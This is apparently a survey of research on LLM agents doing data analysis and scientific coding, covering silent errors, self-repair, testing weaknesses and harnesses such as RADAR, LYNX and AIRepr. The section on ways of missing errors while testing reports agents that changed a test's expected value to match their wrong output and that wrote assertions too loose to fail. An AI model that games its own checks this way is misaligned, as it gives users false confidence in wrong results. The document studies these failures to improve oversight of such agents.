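### Wrong conclusions that begin in the code

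Computation is also far from solved on the same exams. Leban and colleagues sorted all the failures by cause and found that 52% were materially wrong numerical answers, 43% were wrong judgments, and 5% were runs that produced no usable answer. On the hard exam, the numerical share was 55%. Numerical failures often recurred across runs. Among tasks where a model had at least one, 52% failed in all three runs, compared with 8% of tasks where at least one run produced no usable answer.

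Many of these numerical failures are partly failures of interpretation. In 60% of them, the estimate was within 25% of the truth, but the 95% interval missed the true value. Most of the intervals that missed were too narrow. A user who relies on such an interval will have roughly the right effect but be too confident in it.

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) traces how errors in the code affect the conclusion. Researchers in London gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the records of 7,802 eyes treated for a disease that damages central vision. They asked how long patients took to reach good vision, how long they kept it, and how long before their vision became poor. The model wrote its own analysis plan in nine of the 18 runs and received one in the other nine. The researchers had the code and results of a published study of the same data, so they could check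 the numbers and the written conclusions separately.

One run failed completely. The other runs produced 17 written summaries, of which 8 were satisfactory in every respect, 7 had a minor problem and 2 had serious errors. The summaries nearly always matched the numbers in the log, but several of those numbers were wrong. In 7 of the 9 runs where the model wrote its own plan, it used a strict inequality at the boundary and so dropped 184 of the 5,978 eyes that belonged in the first analysis. Two of these runs were among the four that the researchers praised for warning readers against causal conclusions, so careful wording doesn't show that the analysis is sound.

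One of the serious errors came from the code. The model had split the follow-up period into 83,088 rows, where the reference analysis had 35,949, and the result came out backward, with eyes that started with better vision seeming to keep good vision for a shorter time. This should have been a warning, like the negative average in the eight-patient example, but the model called the result paradoxical and offered an explanation for it.

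The researchers attribute the other serious error to the writing. The summary recommended one drug over another for reaching good vision, but the published study had found no difference between the two for that outcome.

The study compares less and more execution only loosely. Claude worked in a chat mode where it could not run scripts on its own, a coding mode where it could, and a more autonomous mode called Cowork where it also chose the programming language. Both serious errors came from Cowork, which produced 5 of the 17 summaries. This would happen by chance about 7% of the time, so the result is suggestive at best. The published analysis used as the benchmark for correctness is also flawed, because it violated one of its method's main assumptions. Claude never tested that assumption in the original runs, but when the researchers later asked for such tests, it carried them out in 17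 of 18 runs.

### Reports that read better than their use of the data

Longer reports are harder to grade because they have no single right answer. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *StatABench*, took 30 problems from competitions in mathematical and statistical modeling and gave them to two agents, both running the model DeepSeek-V3. Gemini 3 Pro graded the reports on seven qualities, each out of 100. Four of them bear on the difference between computation and interpretation:

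| Quality | MathModelAgent | LLM-MM-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rigor of the modeling | 52.5 | 59.0 |
| Authentic use of the data | 56.5 | 39.5 |
| Depth of the analysis | 70.0 | 59.0 |
| Attention to bias in the results | 77.0 | 54.0 |

Both agents scored higher for the depth of their analysis than for their use of the data, so interpretation is not always the weaker part. Human raters gave similar averages.

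However, the grader had no reference conclusion to compare a report with, so a report could sound thoughtful and still be wrong. MathModelAgent follows a rigid template that ensures the expected sections are present, so part of its score of 77 for attention to bias may reflect having a section on bias. The raters also agreed less about its treatment of bias (0.28) than about its use of the data (0.58), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

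Another part of the benchmark suggests that a better harness can greatly improve conclusions that follow almost directly from one calculation, where the difficulty lies in getting the right output. It has 198 practical questions, each of which requires the model to pick the right statistical function and read its output. The grader checked the number and its interpretation together. DeepSeek-V3 answered 53.5% of the questions correctly in a basic tool-using setup and 85.4% in a more elaborate agent framework called CrewAI. GPT-4o-mini rose from 25.8% to 68.2%. Even the basic setup could run tools, so these gains don't measure what a loop adds to one-shot code.

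### Different conclusions from the same data

If a model's conclusion changes from run to run, a user who runs it once can't know which version they got. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, measured this variation for code written without a loop. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, twelve years of public appointment records from the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to combine the files, identify people who had been reappointed, calculate reappointment rates and test whether departments with more appointments had higher or lower rates. Cui and Alexander ran each of 48 configurations ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

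Most runs found no significant relationship, in agreement with a human analyst. But the estimated slopes differed in size and even in sign, and a few runs could have led a reader to report a significant effect. These differences mostly came from choices the models made before the regression, about how to sort the records, what to do with missing department names and which files to include. Each choice can look reasonable in isolation, and a doubtful rule for handling missing names produces no error message for a loop to act on. A loop would have fixed some of the other failures, such as Gemini 3 Flash's mishandling of a file path in every run that split the task into separate scripts, because the resulting error message would have pointed to the problem.

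Agents that work in a loop also give inconsistent answers. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues, 2026) used data from a simulated supply chain in which some producers delivered poor-quality goods. No column recorded quality, so the agent had to trace falling sales back through stores and a wholesaler to the responsible producers and products. The score was the number of producer-product pairs that appeared in both the agent's answer and the correct answer, divided by the number that appeared in either. If four pairs were responsible, an agent that named three of them and one wrong pair would score 3/5, or 0.6.

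The researchers tested 15 configurations of models and reasoning effort, with five runs in each of four conditions. The average score was 0.41 in the basic condition. Clearer instructions and additional summary tables made no real difference. The average fell to 0.23 when the trace left by the bad goods was weaker. The researchers also changed the simulation in that condition, so the weaker trace may not explain the whole drop.

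Even under identical conditions, most configurations gave good answers in some runs and poor ones in others. Some runs scored perfectly, so the data did contain the solution. Reasoning effort mattered a great deal for some models in the same loop. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.37 at low effort and 0.87 at the highest setting, and its runs were also much more consistent at that setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with more effort, averaging 0.46 at low effort and 0.34 at high effort. Łabędzki and colleagues tested no one-shot baseline, so their results don't show whether the loop made the answers better or more variable.

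One task from Leban and colleagues shows how such swings can arise. Treated and untreated cases hardly overlapped on an important background variable, so the estimated effect depended on the shape of the curve the analyst assumed. The true effect was 0.42, but in three runs Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82. Each run ended normally, and a user who saw only the last one would have believed the effect was nearly twice its real size.

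### The comparison nobody has made here

None of these six studies scores computation and interpretation separately while varying only the loop. *DISCOVERYBENCH* compares one round with several but grades only the final statement. The London researchers graded code and conclusions separately, but their three modes differ in more than code execution. The causal exams score judgment separately from estimation but have no one-shot condition.

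A score for the final statement can't settle the question alone. Suppose a finding is sound only if the result is right and the conclusion follows from it. Then:

```
sound findings = right results × sound conclusions among them
```

If a loop raises the share of right results from 50% to 70%, and 60% of right results still lead to a sound conclusion, the final score (the share of sound findings) rises from 30% to 42%, even though the model interprets results no better than before. If right results rise from 50% to 60% but the share of them that lead to a sound conclusion falls from 60% to 50%, the final score stays at 30%. The flat scores in *DISCOVERYBENCH* are compatible with no change in either rate, or with changes that cancel out.

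A direct test would hold the result fixed. Researchers could take correct results from finished loops and ask the same model to write two conclusions from each, one with the full history of the loop and one with only the question, the description of the data, the final code and its output. Graders who don't know which is which would judge whether each conclusion follows from the result. If the conclusions written with the full history were better, that would mean exploring the data helps a model interpret a result as well as compute it. Repeating the test with incorrect results would show whether the history makes a model more likely to notice an error or to explain it away.

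## Why models often fail to correct their own analysis

In the London study of eye patients, Claude got a result that ran backward, called it paradoxical and offered an explanation for it. It had noticed something odd but never traced it to the code. Correcting an analysis takes four steps, and this run stopped after the first:

- noticing that something is wrong
- locating the cause
- fixing it
- keeping everything that was already right

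The chance of a full correction is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded:

```
P(corrected) = P(notice) × P(locate) × P(fix) × P(keep)
```

If a model had an 80% chance of succeeding at each of the four steps, it would correct only 41% of its errors. The chance of noticing a visible error is close to 1 because the harness reports it, but the chance of noticing a silent one can be close to 0, and then skill at repairing errors doesn't help.

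The eight-patient analysis can fail at any of these steps. After script 3 the difference is a plausible 3.5, so the model may never notice the repeated row. If it counts 9 rows for 8 patients, it may still wrongly decide that the prompt is out of date. If it does find the repeated row, it may delete too much. Suppose it deletes every row whose score has already appeared in the file. This correctly removes the second 16, but it also removes patients 7 and 8, whose scores of 12 and 11 match earlier ones. The treated mean becomes the correct 14, the control mean falls from 11 to 10.5, and the difference is still 3.5. The unchanged difference may look like confirmation, even though the model has replaced one error with another.

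### Repair when tests reveal the error

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) studied code repair in a setting where the model didn't have to detect failures itself. They gave Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 programming problems from HumanEval and APPS, a collection of interview and competition problems. The harness ran each program against the full set of tests that defined success. If the program failed, the model received the error message or a failing example, briefly explained what was wrong, and used that explanation to write a repaired program.

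Each repair produces another program, so one study compared self-repair with an equal number of independently generated programs. Starting again usually helped more than repairing the same faulty program again. With GPT-4 on APPS, ten first attempts with one repair each produced up to 20 programs and had 1.05 times the success rate of 20 independent attempts (Pass@20). Two first attempts with ten repairs each produced 22 programs and had only 0.97 times the success rate of their baseline. The largest relative gain was 8% for GPT-4 on APPS and 10% for Code Llama on HumanEval, and some combinations showed no gain.

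The researchers then improved the explanations without changing the rest of the procedure. When a stronger model explained the failures, the weaker model's repairs outperformed both self-repair and independent sampling at every budget. In a smaller experiment, 16 programmers wrote explanations for 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, and GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% with GPT-4's own explanations to 52.6% with the programmers' explanations, and from 3.7% to 14.7% on competition problems.

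GPT-4 wrote the repairs whether the explanation of the error came from a programmer or from GPT-4 itself, so the gap in success shows how much depended on locating the error. Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers' 80. The programmers sometimes said they were unsure, but GPT-4 never did. GPT-4 also had trouble fixing errors, since nearly half of its repairs based on human explanations still failed. The researchers didn't record how long the programmers took, so we can't tell whether their help would be worth the time. Current models may also be much better at locating errors than GPT-4 was in 2023.

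Chen and colleagues report better results for self-debugging, finding that it can match or beat methods that sample more than ten times as many programs. Their paper and the one by Olausson and colleagues used different tasks, different baselines and somewhat different models. On the database questions, Chen and colleagues' baseline had no test to identify the correct query, so it chose one by majority vote over the results, which made extra attempts less useful. The baseline of Olausson and colleagues got credit if any of its programs passed.

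In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and revise their answers to reasoning questions without outside feedback. Accuracy generally stayed flat or fell. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising (oracle feedback).

The three papers' results are consistent if we consider which steps the model had to do alone. With tests, the model knows that a program is wrong and when to stop revising, so it only has to find and fix the error. Without tests or any other outside signal, it also has to judge whether its answer is wrong, and when it mistakes a right answer for a wrong one, it may replace it with a wrong one. If 80% of its answers are right and revision breaks 5% of those, it has to fix 20% of the originally wrong answers to keep the same accuracy.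 The database questions fall in between, because the model had no tests but could see part of the table that its query returned. Even then, Chen and colleagues found that the model did not learn to judge its own queries accurately from examples labeled only "correct" or "wrong", so they had it explain each query first.

### Finite element code with and without a loop

For current models, the most detailed evidence comes from scientific coding rather than data analysis. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) wrote 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which estimates how an object bends, stretches or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces and solving the equations that connect them. Each task comes with a detailed description of the computation and has no data file to explore, so any benefit from a loop should come mainly from testing the code.

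The researchers tested 15 models with one-shot generation, five times per task. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 87.1% of its programs correct. Six other models also ran in two harnesses, which allowed up to 200 rounds, two million tokens and two hours per attempt. SimpleAgent lets the model run Python in a fresh sandbox and accepts a submission only if the latest run ended without an error. OpenHands, the general coding agent from the ScienceAgentBench tests, keeps files between rounds and adds editing, planning and internet access.

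The table gives the percentage of correct programs and Pass^3, the estimated chance that three attempts all succeed:

| Model | One-shot: correct | SimpleAgent: correct | OpenHands: correct | One-shot: Pass^3 | SimpleAgent: Pass^3 | OpenHands: Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8 | 85.9 | 84.7 | 65.9 | 77.1 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2 | 75.3 | 82.4 | 52.4 | 64.1 | 72.4 |
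| Kimi K3 | 62.4 | 72.9 | 52.9 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 30.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6 | 60.0 | 57.6 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 | 57.6 | 56.5 | 38.8 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9 | 65.9 | 44.7 | 14.1 | 53.5 | 27.1 |

SimpleAgent raised the average success rate by about 11 points, but half of that came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest model at one-shot generation. The other five models gained 6 points on average. OpenHands added an average of 4 points across all six, and Kimi K3 did worse with it than with one-shot generation. OpenHands also had access to more information, since some runs downloaded the public files of an earlier version of the benchmark. Those files contained different tasks but may have helped.

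With SimpleAgent, the share of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved at least once in three attempts (Pass@3) rose from 90.6% to 96.5%, and the share it solved all three times (Pass^3) rose from 65.9% to 77.1%. A user would almost always get a correct program within three attempts, but would need to be able to recognize it, because at least one attempt failed on nearly a quarter of tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna's Pass@3 rose by 10 points while its Pass^3 didn't improve, so the loop helped it succeed occasionally on more tasks without making it more dependable.

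These gains may partly come from extra attempts. A perfect selector choosing among three one-shot programs from Claude Opus 5 would be right 90.6% of the time, compared with 85.9% for a single SimpleAgent run. Hamdi and colleagues did not compare the two methods on equal budgets.

### Newly solved and lost tasks

Six models and 17 tasks give 102 model-task pairs for each harness. With SimpleAgent, 10 pairs went from no successes in five attempts to at least one, and another 31 became more reliable, but 11 became less reliable and 1 dropped to zero. With OpenHands, 9 pairs went from no successes to at least one and another 22 became more reliable, but 13 became less reliable and 5 dropped to zero.

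Many of these changes could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 never solved a task on the shape functions of a triangular plate element in one shot, but solved it in two of five attempts with SimpleAgent. If its true success rate were 20% in both settings, it would still fail all five one-shot attempts about a third of the time. Other changes are too large to dismiss as chance, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash's rise from zero to five successes on a task about vibrations in an elastic bar.

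Some of the losses were also large. Kimi K3 solved one version of a task about cracking interfaces in all five one-shot attempts, but in OpenHands it used up its token budget five times without submitting anything. GPT-5.6 Luna went from five successes to none on a three-dimensional dynamics task, even though it submitted a program every time. These losses show that access to a loop can make a model fail at something it could already do. They don't show that an agent wrote a correct program and then broke it, because each attempt started afresh.

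OpenHands hit a budget limit in 83 of 510 attempts, compared with 9 of 510 for SimpleAgent. In most of the remaining failures, the agent had tested and submitted a finished program.

### Six ways to miss an error while testing

Hamdi and colleagues examined all 249 wrong programs that the agents submitted. In every case the agent had checked its work in some way. The researchers sorted the weaknesses in these checks into six categories, and a single run could fall into several:

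- **Poor test coverage** (73.1%). The agent left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a three-dimensional solver only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape.
- **Generic consistency checks** (70.3%). The agent took a general property as proof that the numbers were right. GLM-5.2 relied on checks such as the symmetry of a matrix, which a wrong program can also pass.
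- **Tests that share the code's error** (28.5%). Kimi K3 misread the meaning of a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate the expected results.
- **Changing the test to fit the code** (12.0%). Kimi K3 had a correct expected value for the stress in a metal bar, but replaced it with a calculation that matched its wrong output.
- **Untested late changes** (6.0%). GPT-5.6 Luna edited its program after the tests had passed, and the new version returned an impossible negative value.
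- **Ineffective assertions** (4.4%). GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the displacement it was measuring, so a program that always returned zero would have passed.

Four of these weaknesses keep the agent from noticing an error. An agent that changes the test to fit the code has noticed a mismatch but wrongly blamed the test. An untested late change can break code that was correct. Fourteen of the 15 cases with an untested late change occurred in SimpleAgent, which checks that the latest run ended without an error but not that the submitted code is the code that ran.

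The same mistakes could plausibly occur in data analysis. A generic check that percentages add up to 100 will pass even if the query used the wrong filter. A model that thinks every account holder is an "active customer" will use that definition in both the query and the one that checks it. In the eight-patient example, a model might see 9 rows and change the expected number from 8 to 9.

The percentages are approximate because language models sorted the cases. Three models agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth decided the rest. A more serious limitation is that the researchers analyzed only failed submissions. Agents may test their correct programs just as thinly. If so, poor test coverage would explain why errors went unnoticed but not why they occurred in these runs.

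Writing code and writing tests also seem to be different skills. In a separate part of the study, the models wrote tests without running anything, and a test counted as successful if it accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1, the best at writing code, succeeded with only 49.9% of its tests, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded with 82.6%. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct programs just over half the time but came third at writing tests, with 74.3%.

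### A separate coder and tester

A model that has misread the task may repeat the misreading in every test it writes. Hamdi and colleagues therefore tried having a different model write the tests. This tester worked from the task description and could run the program but not read its source code. It kept its tests from one version of the program to the next and described any failures to the coding model in words. Only the tester could approve a submission.

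| Setup | Correct | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, one-shot | 82.4 | 68.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, one-shot | 87.1 | 79.4 |
| Astra as coder, Fable as tester | 92.9 | 88.8 |
| Fable as coder, Astra as tester | 88.2 | 84.7 |

In one run, the tester, Astra, helped at several steps. Fable's first program for a task about stretching rubber-like material matched a known solution almost exactly, but when Astra tried other shapes and loads, 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable used the feedback to correct one calculation, which reduced the failures to 4. Astra then shifted the whole boundary by the same amount, which should move every point equally, but one interior point moved incorrectly. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative. The third version passed all 27 of Astra's accumulated tests and the benchmark's own evaluation. Because Astra reran the old tests on each version, they would have revealed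 any correction that broke something they covered.

The 88.8% Pass^3 is the highest in the study, but the researchers call this experiment exploratory. They never ran Astra or Fable alone in SimpleAgent, so we can't separate the value of a second model from that of a loop. Fable wrote 75 correct programs out of 85 with a tester, barely more than the 74 it wrote without one. The better pair had the weaker test writer as its tester, which suggests that the separate test-writing scores don't predict much here. The two pairs differ by only four programs, which could be chance. The researchers designed the system after studying failures on the same 17 tasks, so it may do worse on new ones.

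### Which errors feedback fixes

Two studies from 2026 measured how feedback affects different types of error. Both used programming problems with tests and mostly older or smaller models.

Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, gave four models up to ten attempts at 32 hard problems from the practice site LeetCode. After a crash, the model received the error message. After a wrong output, it received the failing test with the expected and actual results. The researchers counted an error as fixed if the next attempt passed more tests:

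| Error | Fixed in Python | Fixed in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Compile error | no cases | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| Runtime error | 24 of 29 (83%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Wrong output | 192 of 572 (34%) | 215 of 612 (35%) |
| Program too slow | 22 of 118 (19%) | 24 of 112 (21%) |

The models usually recovered from compile errors and, in Python, from crashes. The Java results don't support the paper's conclusion that runtime errors in general are easy to fix. Ten of the 17 Java cases came from GPT-4.1-mini, which fixed none of them.

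Wrong outputs were much harder to correct, even though the model was shown the correct output for the failing test. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, made progress on 56% of them, compared with 27% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini. An analyst usually has no expected output to show the model, so the rates for silent errors in data analysis are probably lower.

This definition of "fixed" is also generous. On one problem, all ten of DeepSeek-R1's programs were too slow. The first four passed 99.56% of the tests, the fifth passed 99.85%, and the last five fell back to 99.56%. The fifth attempt counts as a fix, although the model never solved the problem.

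In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) gave models up to two rounds of feedback on C, C++, Java and Rust programs that had failed to compile or had crashed. When the problem was a missing import, feedback removed the error about 80% of the time, but only 12.4% of the programs then passed all the tests. For undeclared variables, the figures were 76% and 5.3%. Declaring a variable is easy, but the model also has to work out what the variable was supposed to contain.

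Runtime errors were harder to fix. Depending on the type, 62.5 to 75.3% of the programs still crashed or no longer compiled after feedback. Another 20.1 to 33.9% ran but gave wrong output, and only 3.6 to 9.9% passed every test.

Models fixed 83% of Python crashes in one study and less than 10% of crashes in the other. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different models, problems and languages, and also defined "fixed" differently. A program that stops crashing often passes a few more tests without being correct. When the new program ran but gave wrong output, feedback had turned a visible error into a silent one. Nogueira and colleagues excluded programs whose first version ran but gave wrong output, so their study doesn't show how often feedback fixes errors that were silent to begin with.

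### Mistakes that persist through a notebook session

A user may ask many questions in one notebook, and later answers often depend on tables and definitions from earlier ones. An unnoticed mistake then becomes part of the data for the next question. If each answer has a 3% chance of introducing such a mistake, the chance of having none after 33 questions is 0.97^33, or about 37%.

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 68 sessions of this kind, built from public notebooks on the data science site Kaggle, with about 33 questions each. In a session about Netflix, question 18 temporarily changes the cutoff for a long film. Question 24 is about the current top markets, but uses their scores from before a penalty introduced earlier in the analysis. The model has to keep track of which version of each definition applies. It can use up to 40 steps of reasoning and code per question,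 and the notebook keeps its variables throughout the session.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of five models, averaging 48.45% correct. The models' accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of the sessions. Accumulated mistakes don't account for all of this drop, since later questions also tend to depend on more of the earlier work. Across the five models, accuracy averaged 44.4% on questions that set up something new and 22.2% on questions that returned to an earlier version of the analysis.

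OpenAI's Codex classified 3,207 wrong answers, and people checked a sample. The share of errors related to session length ranged from 52% for GPT-5.4 to 69% for Kimi K2.6. In the largest group, the model handled the current question correctly but started from a wrong intermediate result. This was more common than forgetting earlier information. Rereading the latest code would not reveal such a mistake, because it is in a table that the model created many questions earlier.

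The models also took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per question as the sessions went on. This could be efficient, because the tables they need already exist, but it also gives them fewer chances to detect errors in those tables.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether a fresh start would help. Partway through each session, they cleared GPT-5.4's notebook but kept the conversation, so the model had to rebuild its variables from the history. The reset slightly improved accuracy in sessions where GPT-5.4 had originally done poorly or moderately well on the remaining questions, but it lowered accuracy considerably in sessions where the model had done well.

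A reset might well clear out bad tables in low-scoring sessions and destroy good ones in high-scoring sessions, but chance would produce some of the same pattern. The researchers grouped the sessions by their scores in the original run, and unusually low or high scores tend to move toward the average when a model repeats the session, with or without a reset. Repeating the sessions without a reset would show how much of the change is due to chance. A user also doesn't know which kind of session they are in, because the wrong tables produce no error message.

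## Adding checks for errors the code does not report

Yan and colleagues measured how many wrong answers get past DS-STAR's verifier. They ran DS-STAR with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,054 tasks from KramaBench, DA-Code and DABStep. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 of them. In 405 of those runs (69.8%), it delivered a wrong result that looked normal and reported no problem. In another 84, it delivered nothing, which a user would notice.

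The researchers assigned each silent error to one of five categories:

- wrong scope or selection, such as an analysis of the wrong rows
- wrong transformation, such as a faulty join
- wrong calculation
- wrong output
- fabricated or unsupported data

In one task, the user wanted two top-five rankings side by side. The agent's code joined the two tables without specifying how their rows matched, so it paired every row of the first with every row of the second and produced 25 rows, most of them meaningless. In another task, the code used an inner join, which keeps only entries that appear in both tables, and this dropped one year of data. Neither join raised an exception, but a row count would have revealed the first error.

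The audit covers only runs that scored zero, so it misses errors in answers that earned partial credit.

### How RADAR checks an operation

Yan and colleagues built a harness called RADAR to catch some of these errors while the analysis is still running. It works in five steps:

1. Before any question arrives, RADAR profiles every file. It records the columns, typical values and exact location of each table, and whether it read the whole table or only part of it.
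2. When a question arrives, the model lists the pieces of information it needs. RADAR ranks the sources by how well they match each piece, and the model picks the relevant ones. RADAR then returns matching rows and passages with their locations, and reports what it left out.
3. The model works by requesting operations of eight fixed types. A "probe" lists a column's values, range and share of empty cells, for example, and a "query" runs SQL. A query has to name its input tables and its result, so RADAR can look up what it already knows about them.
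4. Before a query runs, RADAR compares it with those records. If they conflict, RADAR rejects the query and explains why.
5. After the run, RADAR looks for suspicious results. If a join or filter returns no rows, it adds the relevant values and join keys to the observation. An empty result can be correct, so the model decides whether to revise.

In the ranking task, RADAR rejected the join because it had no pairing condition, and the model then matched the entries by rank. If the join is meant to produce all 25 combinations, the model has to specify that.

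RADAR can also have a model repair a query that crashes. It discards the repair if the new query reads from different data sources than the old one, which prevents one way a repair could replace a crash with an unreported error.

### When a missing value justifies a rejection

Suppose a model is asked for sales in the United States and writes the filter `country = 'United States'`, but RADAR has read only the values "USA" and "Canada" in that column. Whether RADAR should reject the query depends on how much of the column it has read.

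A probe returns a list of values and a separate count, d, of the distinct non-empty values in the column. RADAR treats the list as complete only under these conditions:

```
0 < d ≤ limit
the list has exactly d entries, all different
```

If the column has only two distinct values (d = 2), USA and Canada, a filter for "United States" can't match anything, so RADAR rejects it and returns the two real values. If d is 40 and a preview shows only USA and Canada, "United States" could be among the other 38, so RADAR lets the query run. It also does so if d exceeds the limit or the check doesn't support the SQL's structure.

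In this simple case, the unchecked query would have returned an empty table, and the model would probably have detected the mistake. The same mistake is more dangerous in a larger query. For example, a total of American and Canadian sales would include only Canadian sales but could still look reasonable.

The check establishes only that a value exists, so a wrong value can pass. If the user asked about North America and the model filters on "USA", the query passes. The repeated row in the eight-patient example would pass too, because nothing in the query conflicts with the recorded values. The -99 is easier to find, but only if the model probes the column and looks at its range, since the share of empty cells would be zero.

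### Fewer faulty joins, almost as many wrong selections

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RADAR scored higher than DS-STAR on all three benchmarks and made 289 silent errors where DS-STAR had made 405. The number of runs that delivered nothing fell from 84 to 24. The table also shows what happened when the researchers removed parts of RADAR:

| System | KramaBench | DA-Code | DABStep | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
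| DS-STAR | 48.4 | 46.4 | 32.9 | 405 |
| RADAR without initial evidence from the files | 61.6 | 48.9 | 44.2 | 409 |
| RADAR without checks, feedback or repair | 64.6 | 50.6 | 42.2 | 377 |
| RADAR, complete | 72.3 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 289 |

With only one of its two halves, RADAR leaves about as many silent errors as DS-STAR. This makes sense because a check needs recorded evidence to compare a query with, and the evidence helps little if the model can ignore it. The researchers removed the checks, feedback and repair together, so we can't tell how much the rejections alone contributed.

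Most of the improvement is in transformation errors. Among delivered results, wrong transformations fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, while wrong scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. That is roughly 82 fewer tasks with transformation errors and 10 fewer with scope errors. Scope errors made up 42% of DS-STAR's silent errors and 56% of RADAR's. A harness can check whether a join has a pairing condition without interpreting the user's question, but it can't check that way whether the user wanted trial accounts included.

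RADAR scored lower than DS-STAR on DABStep's easy questions (80.6% against 86.1%) but much higher on the hard ones (47.1% against 22.8%). Even with its checks, RADAR was cheaper and faster than DS-STAR on KramaBench. All 104 tasks cost $1.16, at 89 seconds per task, compared with $3.47 and 307 seconds for DS-STAR. RADAR also led with GPT-5.6 Luna, scoring 73.8 on KramaBench against 61.0 for DA-Agent, the best competing system. DA-Agent, a fairly plain loop, beat DS-STAR and cost about the same as RADAR.

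### Comparing the query with the question

Scope errors call for a check against the user's request. The SQL system in *LYNX* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes one. Once a query runs without an error, the model describes in plain words what the query filters, how it aggregates and what it returns. The model then compares this description with the request and revises the query if they differ. Chen and colleagues used the same idea in their self-debugging work, where it caught the OR that should have been an AND. The description is meant to counter models' tendency to approve their own code when asked directly whether it is right.

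LYNX also has a critic that deals with visible errors. After each failed run, the critic compares the new code and error message with the previous ones. If the error has changed, it records the last repair as a success. If the error is the same, it prompts the model to try a different approach. This helps prevent the repeated edits that were a problem in earlier agents, but a changed error isn't always progress, because a model can get rid of a crash by deleting the filter that caused it.

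Xia and colleagues tested the parts on Spider 2.0-Lite, a set of 547 database questions that require long queries, with the older model DeepSeek-V3:

| Version | Correct |
|---|---|
| Complete | 35.45% |
| Without the comparison with the request | 30.23% |
| Without the critic's memory of earlier errors | 27.36% |
| Without revision | 22.43% |

The comparison with the request adds about 5 points, or 29 questions. Scores varied by about 1 point between repeated runs, so this gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Revision adds 13 points over a version that still had the schema and documentation, which is close to comparing a loop with profiled one-shot code. The budgets were unequal, though, since the complete system needed 4.25 attempts on average.

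Most of the silent errors remained. With the complete system, 88.42% of the final queries ran but only 35.45% were right, so about 53% of the questions ended with a query that ran but returned a wrong result. LYNX gets 59.54% right with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Xia and colleagues didn't repeat the ablations with a model that strong, so the comparison may help either more or less there.

The comparison also fails if the model misreads a term such as "active customers" the same way both times.

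### Rebuilding the analysis from its description

*AIRepr* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds a second model. The first model, the analyst, writes code and a description of its steps. The second, the inspector, receives only the description and basic context such as the file paths, and writes its own code. If both programs give the same result, the analysis counts as reproducible.

This resembles the separate tester for finite element code, but the inspector tests whether the description matches what the code does. A mismatch means that the description is incomplete or that the code does something else. For example, if the description excludes trial accounts but the code includes them, the inspector will get a different number from the code's. The inspector doesn't judge whether the steps suit the question.

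Zeng and colleagues tried five analysts and three inspectors on 1,032 tasks from DISCOVERYBENCH, QRData and StatQA (a set of statistics questions). With a standard step-by-step prompt, 64.4% of the reproducible analyses were accurate, compared with 53.5% of the others (leaving out code that crashed). The difference is real but not very useful for judging a single analysis. If half of all analyses were reproducible, a reproducible one would have a 64% chance of being right, compared with 59% for an analysis picked at random.

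Failing the test isn't strong evidence of an error either. On StatQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate model, at about 81%, but only around half of its analyses were reproducible. Its descriptions apparently left out details that its code got right.

When the researchers sent failed analyses back to the analyst for revision, accuracy on those tasks rose by 4.15% on average. They ran no control in which the analyst tried again without the inspector's feedback, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempt. A simpler method did about as well in some cases. Zeng and colleagues told the analyst to write steps that another person could follow exactly. On QRData, this raised o3-mini's accuracy from 58.5% to 62.1%, while the version with an inspector reached 59.5%.

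Zeng and colleagues warn that the two models can also agree on a wrong answer. In the eight-patient example, the description after script 3 would be "drop scores of -99, average each group and subtract". An inspector that follows it will also get 3.5, because the description doesn't mention the repeated row in the file.

### Asking about hazards before the analysis

A model may be able to state that files can contain repeated rows and still not check for them. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, tested whether models miss such hazards because they can't find them or because nothing prompts them to check. Their benchmark, DiscRun-Bench, has ten groups of data preparation tasks with known hazards. For example, one file lists the S&P 500's members on each date as a single string of ticker symbols. Code that reads only the first symbol will produce a normal-looking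 table that tracks one stock instead of the index. The benchmark scores the data and the warnings separately, so an agent can get credit for correct data but lose credit on warnings for failing to mention a hazard.

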